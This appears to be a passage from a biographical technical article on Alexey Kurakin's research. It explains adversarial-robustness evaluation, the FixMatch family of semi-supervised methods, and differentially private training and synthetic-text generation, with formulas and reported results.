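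Carlini and colleagues mainly call for adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows exactly how the defence works and is trying to break it. Standard attacks with default settings are of little use, because their designers tuned them against older defences. For multi-step attacks, the paper recommends doubling the number of steps and checking that no more attacks succeed. This check would have immediately revealed the weakness of the released logit-pairing network. Carlini and colleagues also point out that few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

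White-box attacks should also do better than black-box ones, since an attacker who has the model's parameters can also use any black-box attack. If they do worse, the gradient is probably misleading, as it was in the ImageNet network that Kurakin trained in 2016. Researchers should also publish their code and the exact model they tested, which would have settled the question that the Google team's reply left open. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as proof that a defence works, because a useless defence could pass every item on it.

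ImageNet classifiers have since become more robust, but researchers now usually measure this at a budget of 4, compared with 16 in the logit-pairing tests. The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compiled results for 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On average, the models correctly labelled 73.1% of clean images and 46.7% of images under attack. Their accuracy on clean images was about 8.5 percentage points lower than that of the same architectures with ordinary training.

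The better models do well above that average. The strongest of four in a November 2026 study by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, correctly classified 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, when each pixel could change by less than 2% of its range. Resistance to such small changes evidently doesn't make a network see as people do. Reznik and colleagues also generated images on which pairs of these robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images designed to set it against another model, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

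### Semi-supervised learning

Kannan and colleagues had noticed that logit pairing resembles virtual adversarial training, a method for learning from unlabelled images. Both teach a network to give similar outputs for two versions of one image, which doesn't require a label. The same idea underlies Kurakin's work on semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The group at Google included David Berthelot, Kihyuk Sohn, Carlini and Colin Raffel.

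An earlier method from the group, MixMatch, had the network guess labels for unlabelled images and then trained it on the guesses. *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) improved the guesses in two ways. The first, distribution alignment, corrects a network that guesses some classes too often. If a tenth of the labelled images are cats but a fifth of the network's recent guesses are "cat", the method halves the probability of "cat" in each new guess and rescales the rest. The second, augmentation anchoring, uses the guess for a lightly altered copy of an image as the target for several heavily distorted copies. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ReMixMatch reached 93.73% accuracy with 250 labelled images. The previous best was 88.92%, and ordinary training with all 50,000 labels gave 96.09%.

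Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, kept the light and heavy alterations and dropped most of the rest. Each training step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. For every unlabelled image, the method works as follows:

1. It makes a weakly altered copy, shifted by up to 12.5% and perhaps mirrored, and the network computes class probabilities for it.
2. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, the method adopts that class as the image's label, called a pseudo-label. Otherwise it ignores the image in this step.
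3. It makes a strongly altered copy, using random distortions and blanking out a patch, and trains the network to give this copy the pseudo-label.

The loss is ℓ<sub>s</sub> + λℓ<sub>u</sub>, where ℓ<sub>s</sub> is the ordinary loss on the labelled images, λ is a weight, set to 1 on CIFAR-10, and

ℓ<sub>u</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>b</sub> 1[max q<sub>b</sub> ≥ τ] · (−ln p<sub>b</sub>)

Here n is the number of unlabelled images, q<sub>b</sub> is the list of probabilities for the weakly altered copy of image b, τ is the threshold of 0.95, and p<sub>b</sub> is the probability the network gives to the pseudo-label on the strongly altered copy. The factor 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

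In a batch of two unlabelled photographs, the network might give the first a probability of 0.97 for "horse", so FixMatch keeps it with the pseudo-label "horse". On the strongly altered copy the network gives "horse" only 0.60, for a loss of −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, and training raises that probability. The second photograph gets 0.80 for "deer", which is below the threshold, so FixMatch drops it and its loss is 0. Averaged over both photographs, ℓ<sub>u</sub> is 0.51 / 2, or about 0.26. The second photograph may return later in training, once its probability passes the threshold. Few images pass the threshold at first and more do as the network improves, so FixMatch moves from easy images to hard ones without a schedule.

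FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, or four per class. Sohn and colleagues re-ran ReMixMatch in the same code and got 94.56% and 80.90%, so with 250 labels FixMatch's main advantage was its simplicity. The improvement in accuracy with 40 labels was larger but less certain, because results varied by several points depending on which images were labelled. With one label per class, accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32%, and when all ten labelled images were untypical of their class, the network learned nothing. ReMixMatch remained better on a harder dataset with 100 classes until the team added distribution alignment to FixMatch.

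The strong distortions were essential. When the team replaced them with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, presumably because a network learns little from being trained to give the same answer for two nearly identical pictures. Lowering the threshold far enough reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which suggests that a few reliable pseudo-labels are more useful than many doubtful ones.

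A fixed threshold is less suitable when the labelled and unlabelled images are of different kinds, such as photographs and sketches. Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues (2021) extended FixMatch to this problem in *AdaMatch*. They set the threshold at 0.9 times the network's average confidence on the labelled images. If that average is 0.85, the threshold is 0.765, and the deer photograph, at 0.80, would now count. AdaMatch also brings back distribution alignment and adjusts for differences in the network's internal statistics between the two kinds of image. On DomainNet, a collection of photographs, drawings and other pictures, it nearly doubled the best earlier accuracy for networks trained from scratch, though only to 28.7%.

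FixMatch is still a common reference point, and *FATE* (2025) calls it one of the most representative methods of its kind. Its benefit is less dependable now that researchers usually start from large pre-trained models. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) compares it with training such models on the labelled images alone. Under one method of choosing the training settings, FixMatch raised accuracy from 43.3% to 50.8% in one test and cut it from 46.7% to 13.9% in another. A pre-trained model has already learned a good deal about images, so unlabelled images help less, and wrong pseudo-labels can substantially reduce accuracy.

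### Other co-authored work

Kurakin's other papers are mostly about robustness, apart from the 2017 one on evolving image classifiers. A 2018 paper found that adversarial images made to fool neural networks can also mislead people who see them only for a moment. Carlini and colleagues cite it as a qualification to their remark that people are far harder to fool than machines. RETVec (2023) is a text encoder, a program that turns words into lists of numbers for a classifier. Its designers trained it to give a misspelled word nearly the same numbers as the correct one, which helps against spammers who misspell words on purpose. DART (2025) applies adversarial training to AdaMatch's problem, to make a classifier resist attacks on a kind of image for which it has no labels.

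## Differential privacy and synthetic data, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, most of Kurakin's papers deal with a different weakness of trained models, which is that they can reveal their training data. *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (Kurakin, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of attack. One determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which matters if the model detects a disease. The other recovers the data itself, such as social security numbers from a language model.

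### The definition and how private training works

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding randomness to a computation. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible results and every two data sets D and D′ that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. The procedure can be the training of a model, in which case the results are the models that training might produce. (The letter ε has nothing to do with the perturbation budget of the earlier sections.)

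The parameter ε limits how much more likely a result can become because of one record. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record is in the data, and then sees the result. If δ is negligible, the attacker can become at most 52.5% certain when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and 99.995% when it is 10. An ε of 10 therefore guarantees very little privacy in theory. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) write in *JAX-Privacy* that actual attacks are often far less successful than the bound allows, partly because the theory assumes an attacker with unrealistic powers, such as seeing every intermediate version of the model.

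The parameter δ allows for rare cases in which the limit fails. It should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one record at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record, called the protected unit. If the unit is a single photograph, the stated ε applies to each photograph, and someone with fifty photographs in the data has much weaker protection.

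The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which other researchers had developed by 2016. Each training step works as follows:

1. The program draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient g for each one. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C, using clip(g) = g · min{1, C/‖g‖<sub>2</sub>}, where ‖g‖<sub>2</sub> is the length of g. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
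3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every component of the sum, and uses the result to update the parameters.
4. It records how much privacy the step has used, which is called accounting.

Adding or removing one example can change the sum in step 3 by at most C, and the noise is meant to hide a change of that size. The accounting assigns each step a smaller privacy loss because any given example is missing from most batches. The total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training for four times as long about doubles ε.

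### Private training on ImageNet

Researchers had mostly tested DP-SGD on small data sets. Kurakin and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, treating the images as if they were sensitive and protecting the privacy of each image individually. Without further adjustment, ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, reached only 6.9% accuracy at an ε of 13.2, and the larger ResNet-50 reached 5.0%. ResNet-50 is the more accurate of the two when trained without privacy, but DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to every parameter, so a larger network receives more noise in total.

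Longer training helped, even though it required more noise per step to keep ε the same. Larger batches also helped, up to a point, because the program adds noise once per batch regardless of batch size. At an ε of 10, the best network trained from scratch still reached only 20.6% accuracy.

Pre-training on public data made the largest difference. The team first trained ResNet-18 without privacy on Places365, a collection of 1.8 million images of landscapes and buildings. They then replaced the last layer, froze most of the others and trained the rest on ImageNet with DP-SGD. With the same batch size and length of training as the 20.6% network, this raised accuracy to 40.7%, although Places365 has no pictures of animals and ImageNet has many. Batches of 65,536 images raised it to 47.9%, with ε = 10 and δ = 10<sup>−6</sup>.

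The paper gives the same network's accuracy without privacy as 75%, but its own measurements were 70.8% for ResNet-18 and 75.3% for ResNet-50. The privacy guarantee also has two weaknesses. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images (n), so δ is roughly 1/n rather than well below it, though Kurakin and colleagues found that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly. They also chose settings such as the learning rate by trying many values on ImageNet itself, and they acknowledge that the stated ε does not cover those trials.

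Two more papers that year, both led by Harsh Mehta of Google, raised accuracy substantially. In *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mehta, Kurakin and colleagues (2022) pre-trained a much larger network on JFT-4B, a collection of 4 billion labelled images that Google has not released. They first removed duplicates of ImageNet pictures from the collection. On ImageNet they trained only the last layer, starting from values at or near zero and taking a single step that used every image. This gave 81.7% accuracy for ε from 4 to 10 and took little compute, because it needed only one pass through the data.

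In *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022) still trained only the last layer but improved the optimization method. Newton's method, a standard way to reach the best parameters in fewer steps, uses a table of second derivatives for each class. Private training has to add noise to each table, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The team instead used a single table, shared by all classes, that describes how the network's features vary together, so the program adds noise to it once and reuses it. Accuracy reached 88.0% at an ε of 8 and 84.3% at an ε of 0.1, which is a strong privacy guarantee, compared with 88.9% without privacy.

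Most of the rise from 47.9% to 88.0% probably came from better pre-training. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) reports 88.5% at an ε of 8 with a pre-trained network, but cites another group's result of 39.2% for private training without additional data. In all the pre-trained cases, the privacy guarantee covers only the ImageNet pictures, so it doesn't protect people whose photographs are in the pre-training collection.

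### Synthetic text from a privately fine-tuned model

DP synthetic data is artificial data generated from real data under a differential privacy guarantee. It helps people who want to look at examples or build a different model, for whom a privately trained model is of limited use. They can share the data, keep it and train any number of models on it, because further computation doesn't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

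Kurakin, Ponomareva and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text*, fine-tuned a language model on sensitive text with differential privacy, then used it to generate new text. Others had tried this using GPT-2, with mixed results. Kurakin and colleagues found that GPT-2's pre-training data already included some of the supposedly private examples, so the earlier privacy guarantee may not have held. They therefore removed from their own pre-training text every sequence of 50 or more tokens (words or parts of words) that also appeared in the test data sets, then pre-trained a model with 8 billion parameters on what remained.

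During fine-tuning, each example began with a label, such as "[imdb] [negative]" for a negative film review, and the model learned to predict the review that followed. The loss ignored the label, so none of the noisy gradient went toward learning to predict labels. To generate data, the team gave the model a label and let it write the rest. The privacy guarantee covered individual texts of up to 512 tokens, long enough for a full review.

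The team compared ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all 8 billion parameters, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains about 20 million new ones in small added matrices. They then trained BERT, a smaller language model, to classify text using only the synthetic examples, and tested it on real ones. The table shows its accuracy, with ε = 1 wherever there is a privacy guarantee:

| Training data for the classifier | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | AG News articles |
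|---|---|---|---|
| Real text, no privacy | 93.7% | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Real text, classifier trained with DP | 88.6% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Synthetic text, all parameters tuned | 79.1% | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| Synthetic text, LoRA | 90.0% | 95.5% | 89.4% |

Tuning all the parameters worked about as well as LoRA without privacy but far worse with it, probably for the same reason that ResNet-50 did worse than ResNet-18. Classifiers trained on synthetic text from LoRA matched or beat those trained privately on the real text. This is surprising because producing a whole data set privately is the harder task. Kurakin and colleagues attribute the result to the large model's public pre-training, which benefits the classifier through the synthetic text. A simple classifier with no pre-training gained the most, reaching 87.6% on IMDB with synthetic text, compared with 69.3% with private training on real reviews.

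All three tests were English classification tasks, and text can be good enough to train a classifier without resembling the original in other ways. The team also tested MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. It ranked synthetic data sets in almost the same order as classifier accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at its best setting.

### Private prediction

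Fine-tuning a model with billions of parameters requires access to the parameters and a lot of computation. In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) made the model's output private without changing the model. They divided the sensitive texts into separate batches and prompted the model with each text to write a similar one. The model processes all the prompts in a batch at once and uses them together to generate one synthetic text, token by token.

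For each prompt, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The program clips the scores to a range from −c to c:

clip(z)<sub>i</sub> = max{−c, z<sub>i</sub> − max<sub>j</sub> z<sub>j</sub> + c}

If c is 10, the highest score becomes 10, a score 5 points lower becomes 5, and any score 20 or more points below the highest becomes −10. The program averages the clipped scores over the batch and picks a token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. It then adds the token to all the prompts and repeats. Because no single text can move the average much, the randomness that language models already use to choose tokens takes the place of added noise.

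Every token chosen this way uses up some privacy. For r tokens from a batch of s texts, the paper's simpler formula gives

ρ = (r/2) · (c/(sτ))<sup>2</sup>,  ε = ρ + √(4ρ · ln(1/δ))

where τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. With settings that worked well in the experiments (s = 250, c = 10, τ = 2 and δ = 10<sup>−6</sup>), 100 tokens cost an ε of about 1.1 and 1,000 tokens about 3.5. A second batch adds nothing to this, because each text belongs to only one batch. The amount of synthetic text can therefore grow with the amount of real text.

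Some tokens, such as the brackets and field names in a structured record, can be predicted without private data. The program therefore also runs a prompt that contains no sensitive text, and takes the token from that prompt's predictions if a noisy comparison shows they are close to the private ones. Only comparisons that lead to a private token use up the privacy budget. In a test on film records at an ε of 1, this raised the share of correctly formatted records from 80.6% to 95.5%, and the total number of records generated, including faulty ones, from about 94 to 893.

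Earlier methods of this kind had produced fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. Amin and colleagues generated between 2,500 and 200,000, enough to train a classifier. Its accuracy was below that of the best private fine-tuning, though in some cases it matched or beat fine-tuning of all the parameters. Private prediction did better when there was little data. With only 1,024 news articles, it gave more useful examples than fine-tuning, which uses its entire privacy budget before it produces anything. According to the paper, Kurakin suggested these limited-data experiments, ran the fine-tuning baselines and, with Weiwei Kong, provided code and infrastructure.

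In June 2025, five of the eight authors, not including Kurakin, criticized their own method in *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference*, written with two new colleagues (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025). They argue that averaging over randomly grouped texts blends different subjects into something typical of none of them. With privacy protection switched off, the 2024 method scored 0.130 on MAUVE for Yelp reviews, compared with 0.872 for a sample of real reviews, so privacy noise was not the main problem. Using a version of the model without instruction training, a new prompt and more examples in each prompt raised the score to 0.460. Grouping similar reviews, without privacy protection, raised it to 0.650.

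To group texts privately, the team took the cluster centres from Wikipedia-based public data and spent an ε of 0.1 on finding out which clusters were large enough to use. The MAUVE scores at a total ε of 10 were:

| Data set | Real data | 2024 method | New model and prompts | With private clustering as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.633 | 0.692 |
| Yelp | 0.874 | 0.136 | 0.415 | 0.449 |
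| New York Times topics | 0.863 | 0.151 | 0.613 | 0.716 |

Clustering helped on all three, but the model and prompts accounted for most of the improvement. The team also tried replacing the average score with the median, which barely changes when one of several similar texts is removed. This gave 0.713, 0.460 and 0.681, with ε values of 2.5, 2.3 and 5.1. These ε values are not comparable with the 10 in the table, because the team calculated them afterwards from the actual data and output, whereas a standard guarantee holds in advance for any data.

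On Yelp, the low similarity did not affect classifier accuracy, which was 91.5% with the 2024 method and 91.2% with clustering and medians. On AG News, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 86.8%. MAUVE can therefore track accuracy less closely than the 2023 correlation suggested, and high classifier accuracy is weak evidence that synthetic text represents the original. The more recent survey by Ponomareva and colleagues still recommends private fine-tuning for the best text, if there is enough data and computing power.

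### Guides and software

That survey is the second of two long guides that Kurakin co-wrote. The first, *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), explains private training to researchers and practitioners, including how to choose a privacy budget and why the protected unit matters. Kurakin and some of his co-authors also presented it as a conference tutorial that year. The 2026 guide, also by Ponomareva and colleagues, covers synthetic tables, images and text, as well as data that stays spread across many devices. It warns against assuming that synthetic data is automatically private, since a generative model can reproduce its training examples almost exactly. It recommends testing synthetic data by attacking it before release, and keeping a record of where people use it afterwards.

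Private training is also easy to implement incorrectly. Most programming errors make a model worse, but an error that weakens the privacy protection can make it more accurate, so it is easy to miss. JAX-Privacy, a free library that Kurakin co-authored, provides tested code for choosing batches, clipping, adding noise and accounting. It can also audit a model by planting artificial examples in some training runs and checking whether an attacker can tell which runs included them. If the attacker succeeds more often than the stated ε allows, there is a mistake.

 

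McKenna and colleagues compared training speed with and without differential privacy on three kinds of network in three sizes. Private training with JAX-Privacy ran at 0.41 to 1.00 times the speed of ordinary training in JAX, the numerical library it builds on. Image networks were slowest, and transformers, the type behind most language models, ran at 0.62 to 0.75 times the ordinary speed. Private training with Opacus, a rival library, ran at 0.10 to 0.41 times the speed of ordinary JAX training. The tests used dummy data on a single consumer graphics card, so speeds on large systems may differ.

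Google used the library to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) object that private fine-tuning leaves the pre-training data unprotected, an objection that also applies to Kurakin's image and text experiments. They used DP-SGD throughout pre-training, with a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They detected no memorised text in a test on about a million training samples. The guarantee does not cover whole documents, which could span several sequences or appear up to seven times.

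Training with differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. The model answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while a non-private Google model of the same size answered 39.8% correctly. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's overall ability to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

Kurakin's connection with *VaultGemma* (2025) is through JAX-Privacy, the library it used. Google's publication page for *VaultGemma* does not list Kurakin as an author, and Kurakin is not in the report's contributor list or acknowledgements. The report's citation for JAX-Privacy also omits Kurakin, so it is unclear whether Kurakin wrote any of the code that VaultGemma used. Kurakin is a listed author of *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 conference talk on the library that Amer Sinha presented.

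### Public statements

Kurakin's talk at the 2023 IEEE conference was about the practical drawbacks of differential privacy. The abstract published by IEEE lists two drawbacks, extra computation and lower model quality, and two proposed ways to reduce them, combining public with private data and using synthetic data. The announcement of Kurakin's panel on adversarial machine learning included a warning that many real applications had been designed without attacks in mind, and a question about how to make systems withstand new kinds of malicious input. It does not record what Kurakin or the panellists said. Neither IEEE's page nor Kurakin's Google Research page contains a statement by Kurakin on broader AI safety, AI risk or governance.
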